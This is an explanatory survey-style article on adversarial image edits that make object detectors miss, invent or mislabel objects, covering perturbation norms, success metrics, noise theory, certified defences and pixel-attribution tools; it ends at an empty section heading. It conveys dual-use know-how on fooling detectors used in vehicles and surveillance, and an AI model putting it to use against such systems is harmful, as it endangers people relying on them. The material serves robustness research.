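# Image changes that make object detectors miss or invent objects, compared by L2 size and visibility

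## Missed and invented objects, and the changes that cause them

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds objects in an image and gives each one a rectangular box, a class label such as "car" or "dog", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and robots rely on detectors. Altering an image can make a detector miss an object that anyone can see, or report one where there is nothing. Some of these alterations are too faint for a person to notice, while others, such as a black rectangle, are obvious. Researchers compare them by visibility and by size. One common measure of size is the L2 norm, a single number computed from the pixel differences between the altered image and the original.

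### From image to boxes

A detector generates far more boxes than it reports. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector with two alternative output stages, or heads. The denser head produces 8,400 candidate boxes per image. Most of them lie on background, and many of the rest are duplicates covering the same object.

*DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes how non-maximum suppression (NMS) filters the candidate boxes in two steps. The software first drops every box whose score is below a confidence threshold. It then compares the remaining boxes of each class in pairs by their intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If a pair's IoU exceeds a second threshold, it drops the box with the lower score. For example, under an IoU threshold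 of 0.7, two "car" boxes with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and an IoU of 0.85 would be reduced to the 0.9 box. Standard NMS deletes overlapping boxes rather than averaging them, though people often call this "merging".

A missed object may be one that the model scored at 0.24 when the confidence threshold was 0.25. Zhao and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv8 with different settings and found that a badly chosen threshold produced many false boxes or many misses, even on unaltered images. Any success rate for an image change therefore applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

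The filters should also make adding an object easier than removing one, at least in detectors with a dense set of candidates. A change can add an object by raising just one of thousands of candidate boxes above the threshold. To remove an object, it has to push every candidate box on that object below the threshold, because NMS no longer deletes the lower-scoring boxes once the best one falls.

Experiments on image changes mostly use three families of detector. One-stage detectors, the best known being the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") line, predict boxes and labels in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first use a region proposal network to find areas likely to hold an object, then classify and refine each proposal. Transformer-based detectors such as DETR and its faster descendant RT-DETR start from a fixed number of "object queries", each of which yields at most one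 object. Training matches every real object to exactly one query, so duplicates are rare and a score threshold is enough without NMS. The families have since become less distinct. The default head of YOLO26, for example, also works without NMS and returns at most 300 boxes.

A detector's design matters because some attacks exploit one component. PhantomSponges, for instance, slows the detector down by flooding NMS with invented boxes, and generating it requires a YOLO model.

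### Three outcomes on one picture of a car

In *Out-of-the-box* (2025), Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler of King's College London tested all three families and illustrated the possible outcomes on a single photograph, in which YOLOv11 detected a car with a confidence of 0.54. They then altered only pixels from the car's minimal sufficient pixel set, a smallest set of pixels that still yields the detection when everything else is masked. Some of those pixels lay inside the car's bounding box and some outside.

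One edit, to pixels outside the box, caused a removal, leaving no detections. Shifting the pixels inside the box by a small distance caused a label change, from car to truck, with a confidence of 0.417. Adding a constant to the values of the inside pixels produced two trucks, at 0.345 and 0.312. This counts as an addition because the detector still found the car, at 0.269, half its former score.

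After another edit, which shifted the outside pixels, the detector reported a bench at 0.398 and no car. This is a label change if the bench's box overlaps the car's old box enough, and otherwise a removal plus an addition. Studies use different IoU thresholds for this. Many papers call removal "vanishing" or "hiding", addition "fabrication", and label change "mislabelling" or "miscategorisation".

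### The changes themselves

Plain noise adds a random number to every pixel. Boundary noise does this only within a band around the detected box, on the assumption that disturbing an object's edges is enough to make the detector miss it. Navaratnarajah and colleagues used both as baselines for their own method, BlackCAtt, which adds noise to the pixels that matter to the detection according to an importance map (guided noise).

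Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes fine texture but barely changes flat areas. Blackout sets the chosen pixels to one fixed dark value. In a photograph of a cat, Navaratnarajah and colleagues removed YOLO's detection once by blurring and once by blacking out part of the minimal sufficient pixel set, some of which lay outside the cat's box. The whole cat remained easy to see in both pictures.

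Pixel blending mixes the image with other content, such as background or a second photograph: new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × other value. With a = 0.2, a pixel of grey level 100 mixed with one of 200 becomes 120. At a = 1 nothing of the original is left, and the edit amounts to pasted content, for example a printed pattern or a cut-out object laid over part of the scene. Research papers usually call such an insert a patch. (The BlackCAtt method named "Blended" does something else. It combines two importance maps to decide where noise goes, and it never mixes pixel values with another picture.)

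### What the person making the change knows

The least informed attacker sees only the labels and boxes, as an ordinary user does. BlackCAtt, in its basic form, needs no other information. The attacker tries edits and checks whether the box is still there, getting a yes or no each time.

Confidence scores make the search much easier. If a change lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.71, the detector still finds the object, but the attacker knows to continue in that direction. An attacker who has the model's architecture and weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change for every pixel that lowers the score fastest. Attackers without such access sometimes compute a perturbation on a stand-in model and hope that it also works on the target.

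The usual labels for these levels, black-box, grey-box and white-box, are unreliable. The EBAD attack, for example, builds a perturbation on several stand-in models and refines it by querying the target. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists it as black-box. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) lists it as grey-box because it needs the target's loss, a number computed from the target's scores. Checking exactly what the attacker could read is safer than relying on the label.

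### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation, written δ, is the altered image minus the original, value by value. For N values, three norms summarise it:

- L0 = (number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0) / N
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²)
- L∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

Some authors leave L0 as a plain count; dividing by N turns it into a share. Plain L2 has a drawback of its own: it grows with the number of pixels, so the same faint noise scores higher on a larger photograph. The normalised L2 removes this by taking the mean before the root and putting pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

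normalised L2 = √((δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²) / N) / 255

Take a grey image of four pixels and two ways of altering it, with δ in grey levels out of 255.

| Perturbation δ | L0 | L2 | Normalised L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 20 | 10/255 | 20 |
| (10, −10, 10, −10) | 1.00 | 20 | 10/255 | 10 |

Changing one pixel has the same L2 size as changing four pixels by half as much, because L2 squares each difference before adding them. The one-pixel change is smaller under L0 but larger under L∞. A colour image has three values per pixel, so a 640 × 640 image has about 1.23 million values. At that size, a normalised L2 of 10/255 corresponds to a plain L2 of roughly 11,000 grey levels.

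Navaratnarajah and colleagues describe their L2 as "squared Euclidean", normalised by height, width and channel, but their numbers fit the root form above. If the measure were squared, their limit of 10/255 would allow a typical change of about 50 grey levels rather than 10. Their results rule out a squared measure. One attack that altered 0.5% of the pixels had an average L2 of 0.041, but with pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared change cannot exceed 0.005 when so few pixels change.

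Winter and colleagues, by contrast, compute L2 on values from 0 to 255. They also found that the strength setting ε, which papers quote as if it were the size of the change, means different things in different attacks. In EBAD it caps the final L∞, but in CAA it limits only each step of the computation. OSFD, run with ε = 5, produced an L∞ of 7. None of these norms was designed to model human sight. LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, tries to do so.

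### Counting success

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of images on which the change had its intended effect. Papers define that effect differently. Nguyen and colleagues cite a removal attack whose authors count an image as a success only if every box in it disappears. For EBAD, success means that one chosen object receives the chosen wrong label at an IoU above 0.3. A made-up example shows how much the definition affects the success rate. Suppose somebody adds noise to four photographs and the detector returns the following.

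| Image | Detections before | Detections after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

The same detector outputs give three different success rates, depending on how success is defined. If losing at least one detection counts as success, the attack worked on A, B and D, a rate of 75%. If the image has to end up with no detections, it worked only on A, a rate of 25%. Counting objects instead of images gives 60%, because six of the ten detections disappeared.

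Navaratnarajah and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only images with exactly one detection, where the first two rules coincide. Their main results therefore describe unusually simple scenes. In a side experiment on 200 images with several detections, the success rate for removal under an L2 limit dropped to 5%.

Images that the detector failed on from the start also inflate success rates. With a fifth photograph in which the detector found nothing even before the noise, the "empty image" rule would count two successes out of five, or 40%. Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, argued that researchers should discard such images, and kept only those in which the detector had found at least one object of the class under attack. They pointed out that the best detectors of the time scored below 60 on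 COCO, the standard collection of labelled everyday photographs. The largest YOLO26 model still scores 57.5, though it is built for speed.

Teli and Oh also reported two measures from earlier work on removal. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object above a set confidence. The instance-level blind degree is the average number of such objects per image. Despite the name, a lower blind degree means that the detector finds fewer objects. If every detection in the four-photograph example is above the set confidence, the image-level figure falls from 1.0 to 0.75 and the instance-level figure from 2.5 to 1.0.

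Error rates are also easy to confuse, because papers define the false-positive rate differently. The false-negative rate is the number of missed objects divided by the number of real objects. For the false-positive rate, Winter and colleagues divide false detections by all detections, so two false boxes among ten give 20%. Nguyen and colleagues divide false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives, which are absent objects that the detector correctly did not report. An image has no natural number of absent objects. If each rejected candidate of an 8,400-box detector counted as one, the same two false boxes would give about 0.02%.

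### Average precision, and why one benchmark split it

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard measure of a detector's accuracy, and many studies report how much it falls. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number for each class, and mAP is the mean over the classes. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the real object passes a set value. Winter and colleagues set that value at 0.5, while Nguyen and colleagues use the name mAP only for an average over several IoU values.

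A fall in mAP doesn't reveal which kind of error caused it. If the detector draws a perfect box around a car but labels it "truck", mAP counts a missed car and a false truck. It also counts a missed car if the detector doesn't detect the car at all. Winter and colleagues at CEA List, a French research institute, therefore added two scores to their benchmark. APloc is average precision with all classes treated as one, so the mislabelled car counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the fraction of real objects that are detected with the right label.

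EBAD, which aims to change labels, cut the mAP of the detector YOLOv3 by 74.5% of its original value, while APloc fell by only 19.5% and CSR by 51.0%. YOLOv3 was still finding most of the objects but mislabeling them, which mAP alone would not show.

Localisation failures affect CSR, although it was presented as independent of them. A missed object stays in the denominator and lowers the ratio just as a mislabelled one does. CSR and APloc therefore have to be read together. A drop in CSR with a steady APloc points to wrong labels, while a drop in both may come from missed objects.

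These numbers reflect invented objects less clearly than missed ones. Extra boxes do not affect CSR, because they do not change how many real objects the detector got right. They can lower APloc, but average precision ranks detections by confidence, so false boxes that rank below the true ones have little effect. PhantomSponges is designed to make detectors invent objects, yet it lowered YOLOv3's APloc by just 10.1%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to its use of one fixed perturbation for every image, which is probably part of the explanation. The ranking may well be another part, and an experiment on invented objects is more reliable if it counts the new boxes directly.

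## Theory: what an L2 limit allows each kind of change

Under a normalised L2 limit of 10/255, someone could add faint noise to every pixel of a photograph, black out a small square or blur a whole lawn. The same formula gives how far each change can go, because L2 depends only on how large the pixel differences are and how much of the image they cover.

### The L2 cost of each change

Let r be the normalised L2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a change covers a fraction f of the image and has a root-mean-square size c inside that area. The squared differences average c² inside the area and 0 outside it, so their mean over the whole image is c²f. Taking the root gives

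r = c√f

For noise with a mean of zero, c is the standard deviation s, so the L2 is s√f. The L2 of a single draw differs slightly from this, typically by less than 0.1% over the 1.23 million values of a 640 × 640 colour image. For the same L2, noise confined to a quarter of the image can be twice as strong as noise over the whole image, and noise confined to 1% of it can be ten times as strong.

Blacking out a region sets its pixels to 0, which changes each one by its original brightness. Here c is the region's root-mean-square brightness m, and the L2 size is m√f. Blacking out a white van therefore makes a larger L2 change than blacking out a dark coat of the same area. A region with a mean brightness of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.22 has an m of about 0.5. Filling it with its average grey instead of black gives an L2 size of only 0.22√f, less than half as large.

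Pixel blending at strength a changes each value by a × (other value − old value). If D is the root-mean-square difference between the old and other values, the L2 size of the change is aD√f. Blackout is blending with black at a = 1.

Blur changes an image only by removing detail, so blurring a flat patch of sky adds nothing to the L2 size, however strong the blur. If a fence has stripes that alternate between grey levels 100 and 140, a blur strong enough to merge them turns everything to 120, which changes each pixel by 20 levels. Blacking out the same fence changes the pixels by about 122 levels (root mean square), so within a given L2 limit someone could blur 37 times as much fence area as they could black out.

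When two edits cover separate areas, the squared L2 size of the combined change is the sum of their squared L2 sizes, r² = r₁² + r₂². Four separate black squares, each 25 pixels wide, therefore have the same combined L2 size as one black square 50 pixels wide if they cover equally bright content.

### Two limits on a 640 × 640 photograph

Navaratnarajah and colleagues used limits of 10/255 and 4/255 in different experiments. The table gives the largest change each limit allows, calculated with the formulas above.

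| Change | r = 10/255 | r = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the whole image | s = 10 grey levels | s = 4 |
| Noise on a 128 × 128 square (4% of the image) | s = 50 | s = 20 |
| Noise on a 64 × 64 square (1%) | s = 100 | s = 40 |
| Black square, m = 0.5 | 50 pixels wide | 20 pixels wide |
| Black square, m = 0.2 | 125 pixels wide | 50 pixels wide |
| Pasted square, D = 0.3 | 84 pixels wide | 33 pixels wide |
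| Blending over the whole image, D = 0.3 | a = 13% | a = 5% |
| Blurred stripes, as on the fence | 320 × 320 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |

The area of the black square comes from f = (r/m)². With m = 0.5 and r = 10/255, f is 0.00615, or about 2,520 of the 409,600 pixels. Noise with a standard deviation of 100 often pushes pixels past the ends of the brightness scale. Clipping reduces those changes, so the noise's actual L2 size is somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

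Many papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and report the plain L2, which is r multiplied by the square root of the number of values in the image. For a 640 × 640 image with three colour channels, that square root is about 1,109, so an r of 10/255 gives an L2 of 43.5 and an r of 4/255 gives 17.4. Engineers who work on image compression prefer the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 20 × log₁₀(1/r) decibels, where a higher number means a smaller change. The two limits are about 28 and 36 dB.

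All these sizes assume that the limits apply to the root-mean-square value, as the sparse-attack figures in the BlackCAtt paper imply. If they applied to the mean-square value instead, a limit of 10/255 would allow a black square about 250 pixels wide on mid-grey content.

The paper's plain-noise results support the same reading. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tried noise scales from 5 to 40, presumably in grey levels. A squared limit of 10/255 would allow noise of up to about 50 levels, which covers every scale they tried. Plain noise should then have succeeded at least as often under the L2 limit as under their LPIPS limit, but it succeeded less often for all three outcomes.

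### Random noise and aligned noise

Two perturbations with the same L2 can have very different effects on a detector. To see why, we can treat a candidate's score as a linear function of the image's d pixel values, S(x) = w·x + b. The vector w is the gradient, which gives the rise in score per unit increase in each pixel value. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If δ has a plain L2 length of ρ, it can move the score by at most ρ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the gradient. It does so when it points exactly along or against the gradient.

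Random noise of the same length changes each pixel value by an amount with standard deviation ρ/√d. Some of these changes raise the score and others lower it, so their effects mostly cancel. The variances of these effects add up to ρ²‖w‖²/d, so the score typically moves by ρ‖w‖/√d, up or down with equal probability. Aligned noise moves the score √d times as far. For example, if 10,000 pixel values matter equally, changing each by one unit in the right direction moves the score 10,000 times as far as changing one value. If the directions are random, the score typically moves only about 100 times as far.

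For a 640 × 640 colour image, √d is about 1,109. Suppose aligned noise with a normalised L2 of 0.1 grey levels is just enough to push a score below the threshold. Random noise would need a standard deviation of 111 grey levels to typically change the score by the same amount, and even then only about one draw in six would lower it enough.

Aligned noise can be this faint in practice. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) used gradients to attack SSD, a one-stage detector, under a plain L2 limit of 3, which equals a normalised change of about 1.5 grey levels on their 300 × 300 images. An attack meant to make objects vanish cut SSD's mAP on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes, from 78.7 to 2.2.

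*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a more general version of the √d rule. It covers image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, and measures the shortest perturbation that changes the label. In what the paper calls the semi-random case, the attacker can only combine m randomly chosen directions in the space of all possible images. For a linear classifier, the shortest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as long as the best unrestricted one. This ratio is √d when m = 1, as for random noise, and falls to 1 when m = d, because the attacker can then use any perturbation.

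Because of the square root, an attacker who can use only 1% of the directions needs a perturbation just ten times longer than the optimum. For example, Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It changed the classifier's label, but the words remained invisible in the picture.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured the ratio on real neural networks, using 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset. The average length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one for every m/d they tested, from 1 down to 1/100. Even the smallest m they tested was far larger than the m = 1 of a single random direction. They illustrated that case with a photograph of a cauliflower, which a network labelled "artichoke" after they added random noise. The noise was clearly visible because √d was about 400.

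### Noise on the pixels that matter

An attacker without gradients can still do better than plain noise by choosing where to put it. Suppose the noise covers a fraction f of the pixel values, and these account for a share e of the gradient's squared length. For the same L2, the noise can be 1/√f times as strong as plain noise, though it acts on only part of the gradient, with length √e × ‖w‖. Overall, the score moves

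√(e/f)

times as far as it does under plain noise.

If 4% of the values hold half of the gradient's squared length, the gain is √(0.5/0.04), or about 3.5. Good placement then reduces the disadvantage against aligned noise on a 640 × 640 image from a factor of 1,109 to 314. Most of the gap remains because the attacker still doesn't know whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

Restricting the change to an arbitrary region brings no gain on average, because the region's share of the squared gradient is about the same as its share of the image, so e/f is close to 1. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports a compatible result for linear classifiers. It allows Gaussian noise of any covariance, including noise that leaves some pixels untouched, and finds that robustness still scales with √d if the classifier's weights are random, so concentrating the noise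 helps only when its placement is based on some knowledge of the weights.

Boundary noise relies on a guess of this kind. It beats plain noise if the band around the box contains more than its share of the gradient, and does worse if it contains less. Guided noise replaces the guess with an importance map. Tools such as those used in BlackCAtt build this map by masking parts of the image, which makes it an imperfect substitute for the gradient. Masking a region completely may change the detector's output a lot even if faint noise there changes it little.

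At equal L2, confining aligned noise to some of the values can only reduce its effect, and the largest possible effect falls to √e times the unrestricted maximum. In the example above, an attacker with gradients keeps 71% of the effect while changing only 4% of the values, so L0 falls far more than the effect does.

### Where the linear model breaks down

The L2 formulas hold for edits of any size, but the linear model of the score holds only for small edits. A 50-pixel black square changes the affected pixels by half of the brightness scale, which is too large a change for the linear model. The score's gradient at the original image therefore gives little information about how a detector will respond to the square.

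The model is also less reliable for random noise, which has to travel so much further than aligned noise to reach the decision boundary that a slight bend in the boundary matters more. Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to non-linear classifiers on condition that the boundary between two classes is flat enough, measured by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary from either side. For a single random direction, their condition requires a radius at least 5d times the distance from the image to the boundary, which is more than six million times at 640 × 640. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in plots of two-dimensional slices they found that boundaries were nearly flat except where those of different classes met.

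Curvature can also make random noise more effective than the linear model predicts. The linear effect of the noise averages to zero, but the effect of curvature doesn't. To second order, noise of standard deviation s shifts the average score by s²/2 times the sum of the score's second derivatives with respect to each pixel value. If that sum is negative, more noise lowers the average score. A detector could therefore miss an object because of random noise even though no individual draw lines up with the gradient.

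Detectors add complications that Fawzi and colleagues did not face. Their proof assumes smooth boundaries, but a detector's output changes abruptly when a score crosses the threshold or NMS deletes a box. Each candidate box also has its own gradient, so noise aligned against the best candidate on a car may leave the second-best one above the threshold. Winter and colleagues explain that the training loss for deciding whether boxes contain objects sums a term for every candidate. An attack that follows the gradient of such a sum is a compromise between many boxes.

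### One box to add, many to remove

In theory, additions should be easier than removals, mainly because an addition needs only one candidate to score above the detection threshold, while a removal has to push every candidate on the object below it. In the linear model, each candidate has an L2 distance from the current image to the nearest point where its score crosses the threshold. The distance to the nearest addition is the smallest of thousands of these distances. A removal requires a change at least as large as the largest distance among the object's candidates that are above the threshold.

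A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. A dense detector's 8,400 candidates correspond to three grids over a 640 × 640 image, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide (80² + 40² + 20²). Suppose 20 of them lie on a dog and the remaining 8,380 on background. Suppose also that random noise lifts any given background candidate above the threshold with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, and that it pushes any given candidate on the dog below the threshold with a probability of 90%. If all candidates behave independently:

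- P(at least one addition) = 1 − 0.9999^8,380 ≈ 57%
- P(removal) = 0.9^20 ≈ 12%

Addition comes out almost five times as likely, although each background candidate is 9,000 times less likely to cross than each candidate on the dog.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that candidates are independent. The 20 candidates on the dog draw on nearly the same pixels and will tend to fall together. If they always did, removal would succeed 90% of the time. Background candidates also change together. If the 8,380 behaved like 84 independent ones, the chance of an addition would drop to 0.8%. The calculation therefore shows that a large number of candidates can outweigh a very small probability for each one, but it can't predict a success rate.

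Background candidates start with low scores, which tends to make adding an object harder than removing one. With a threshold of 0.25, the car from the first section, detected at 0.54, is missed once its odds fall by a factor of 3.5. A background candidate that starts at 0.001 is detected only if its odds rise by a factor of 333. Addition is easier only if some candidates start much closer to the threshold, perhaps on a shadow or a bush that vaguely resembles an object, or if the detector's scores rise more readily than they fall.

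The number of candidates matters less to an attacker with gradients. If the gradients of all 20 candidates on the dog point the same way, a single perturbation lowers all the scores, and it only has to be as long as the one needed for the most difficult candidate. If the gradients are at right angles to each other and the candidates are equally far from the threshold, the squared lengths of the perturbations needed for each candidate add up, so the total perturbation has to be √20, or about 4.5, times as long as for one candidate. That increase is small compared with the factor of 1,109 between aligned and random noise.

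An attack can also add boxes without raising any scores. Daedalus, as Winter and colleagues describe it, shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so the duplicates on an object survive NMS and appear as separate detections. Transformer-based detectors have no NMS to exploit in this way, and they have far fewer candidates. With 300 queries instead of 8,380 background candidates, the chance of an addition in the calculation above falls from 57% to 3%. The advantage of addition should therefore be smaller on these detectors, but Navaratnarajah and colleagues found additions much more common than removals on RT-DETR too, which the number of candidates alone cannot explain.

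In another test, Lébé and colleagues ran a removal attack and an addition attack under the same L2 limits. Across their detectors, datasets and limits, the addition attack lowered mAP further in 12 of 21 comparisons and the removal attack in the other nine. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the addition attack lowered an ordinary SSD's mAP from 79.8 to 21.1 at a plain L2 limit of 1, while the removal attack lowered it to 32.7. At a limit of 3 the order reversed, with 5.7 for addition and 1.6 for removal. These results suggest no clear advantage for either attack, though mAP is a poor way to count additions. Both attacks also had full access to gradients, and the linear model predicts only a small difference in that case.

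### Guarantees within an L2 radius

A certificate proves that no perturbation shorter than a given L2 length can change a result, whatever method produced the perturbation. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced what they describe as the first certified defence for object detectors.

Their method builds on randomised smoothing, a technique for classifiers. The software classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the winning label has a probability p above one half under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an L2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the winning label, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 92.5%, this limit is 0.36.

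Voting is harder with a detector's output, because it consists of coordinates. Averaging them works badly because a few wild boxes can shift the mean a long way, and the guaranteed range depends on the most extreme coordinates possible. Chiang and colleagues used the median instead. They made 2,000 copies of each image, added fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 (about 64 grey levels) to each, cleaned the copies with a denoising network and ran an unmodified detector on them.

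The detector returns a varying number of boxes in no fixed order, so Chiang and colleagues grouped the boxes by label and by position on a 3 × 3 grid, then ordered each group by location. This lines up boxes that belong to the same object. Where a copy had fewer boxes than others, they filled the gap with infinity. They then took the median of each coordinate, treating the label as one more coordinate.

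The guarantee comes from other percentiles of the values found on the unattacked image. An attack with an L2 length of up to ε can move the median no further than the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ), which are the 7.5th and 92.5th for ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25. For example, if the left edge of a dog's box lies between pixels 100 and 112 in the middle 85% of noisy copies, no attack of this size or smaller can push the median edge outside that range. Since 2,000 copies give only an estimate of the percentiles, Chiang and colleagues widened the range until it held with 99.999% confidence.

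They counted a box as certifiably correct if its label could not change and its IoU with the real object stayed above 0.5 in the worst case. To find the worst case, they tried all 16 combinations of the extreme coordinates. A box that an attack could make disappear fails this test. Additions enter through precision, which they calculated by dividing the certified boxes by the largest number of boxes that an attack could produce. The results on COCO, at an IoU of 0.5, were:

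| Detector | AP without smoothing | AP with smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing reduced each detector's accuracy by at least a third, and little of what remained could be guaranteed. The radius of 0.36 is also tiny. Chiang and colleagues did not normalise their L2, so on a 640 × 640 colour image this radius amounts to a root-mean-square change of 0.08 grey levels, about 120 times less than the 10/255 limit. Turning one mid-grey pixel black has an unnormalised L2 of 0.87, which is already outside the radius.

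The √d gap explains much of this. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on every value of such an image has a plain L2 of about 277. A detector that still works under random noise of that size is guaranteed to withstand aligned noise only up to 1/770 as large.

A low certified score doesn't mean attacks within the radius succeed. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed YOLOv3 with DAG, a gradient-based method, the detector's recall fell by just 1.1%. They concluded that their bound is probably loose. The attack may also have been weak, since it took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies.

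Running a detector 2,000 times per image rules out most real-time uses. The problem is worse for classifiers, for which *RRISE* (2026) cites up to 100,000 noisy copies per image and over 1,500 hours of GPU time to certify 50,000 images. *RRISE* uses a second neural network to predict the outcome of the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Neither method has yet produced certificates for boxes.

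Lébé and colleagues discuss two other projects, both from 2025, that tried to verify detectors without sampling. VerifIoU, by Noémie Cohen and colleagues, bounds the worst-case IoU of detectors that find a single object. Nirala and Sarkar certified a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in 128 × 128 image crops, but they limited the L∞ size of the image change rather than its L2 size. Lébé and colleagues say these methods do not yet scale to large detectors.

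Lébé and colleagues' own detector, LipSSD, has a Lipschitz constraint on the layers that lead to its class scores, which limits how fast those scores can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if a perturbation of length ρ never moves its output by more than Lρ. This is the same bound as in the linear model, with L in place of ‖w‖, but it also applies to nonlinear functions. On Pascal VOC, the vanishing attack reduced an ordinary SSD's mAP to 2.2, while LipSSD kept 37.4. However, LipSSD was less accurate on unaltered images, with an mAP of 56.6 against 78.7. That gap was much smaller on KITTI, at 76.8 against 79.8. These are measured results, without certified guarantees. The layers that predict box coordinates remain unrestricted, so the design doesn't bound how far a box can move.

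## Single edits to chosen regions: blurring, blacking out, replacing and pasting

The simplest way to test a detector is to change one region of a photograph and run the detector again. Such edits are often too large for the linear model to predict their effects, so only an experiment can show what they do. The experimenter has to choose which region to change and what to put there.

### How software finds the pixels behind a detection

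In their first experiments, Navaratnarajah and colleagues edited minimal sufficient pixel sets, which they found with ReX. This tool masks parts of an image and checks whether the model's answer changes. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, which began as a tool for image classifiers. ReX replaces masked pixels with a masking value, such as black. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it is enough on its own to produce the model's answer. An exact search would have to test too many pixel combinations to be practical, so ReX approximates the set in two stages.

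ReX first ranks the pixels by "responsibility". It cuts the image into four random rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of visible and masked rectangles. A rectangle that yields the original label by itself gets a responsibility of 1. If two rectangles are needed, each gets 1/2. ReX then cuts the rectangles with high responsibility into four smaller ones and repeats the test, until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. One set of cuts can be misleading. For example, if the important pixels are in the exact middle of the image, all four quarters come out equally important. ReX therefore repeats the process from many different random cuts and averages the results.

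In the second stage, ReX starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original label again. The restored pixels form the set, which averaged 3% to 5% of the image in Chockler and colleagues' experiments. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus". ReX has checked that each set is sufficient, but a set may include pixels that a better search would have left out.

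A detector can return several boxes, and each one needs its own set. In *You Only Explain Once*, Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) masked parts of all detected objects at once, which cut the average number of YOLO runs from 2,071 to 271 for images with ten objects. They also kept each set inside its bounding box, assuming that the box contains all the information the detector needs. Navaratnarajah and colleagues, from the same research group, let the sets extend beyond the box. Their search takes about 2,125 runs per image.

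*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, which lays a coarse grid over the image, typically 16 × 16 cells, and hides each cell with a probability of one half. It then runs the detector on the masked image and finds the candidate box that best matches the original detection. The match score is the product of the candidate's IoU with the original box, the similarity of their class probabilities, and the candidate's objectness, which is its score for containing any object. After about 5,000 masks, D-RISE adds the masks together, each weighted by its score. Regions that were usually visible when the detector still found the object get the highest values.

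D-RISE produces an importance map but no pixel set, so Navaratnarajah and colleagues applied ReX's second stage to the map to get one. D-RISE also needs the detector's scores, while ReX needs only labels and boxes.

Both tools judge a detector by its response to images it would never normally receive. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), a study of classifiers, reports that virtually every masked image ReX creates is out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training images. *3D ReX* (2025) adds that the right masking value is open to debate and often depends on the dataset, the task and the model. A set sufficient against a black background might not be sufficient against a grey one.

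### Sets that extend beyond the box

Navaratnarajah and colleagues examined 5,437 sets for YOLO, and about 62% of them included pixels outside the detected box. The share was 63% for RT-DETR. They report 75% for Faster R-CNN, but the percentages in the underlying table add up to 106%, and rescaling them to total 100% gives about 70%.

These figures count a set even if only a few of its pixels lie outside the box. On average, about 86% of a YOLO set was inside the box, and fewer than 1% of the sets were entirely outside. The average share inside was 53% when YOLO's confidence was below 0.29 and 94% when it was above 0.91.

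One explanation is that detectors use an object's surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues had already noticed this in their maps, which highlighted ski poles when the detector found skis and a tap when it found a sink. The search method may also contribute. ReX spreads responsibility evenly over each rectangle, so a rectangle that straddles the edge of the box gives some of the background the same rank as the object. Editing the pixels outside the box can help separate these explanations, because changing pixels the detector doesn't use should have no effect.

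### Four edits, inside and outside the box

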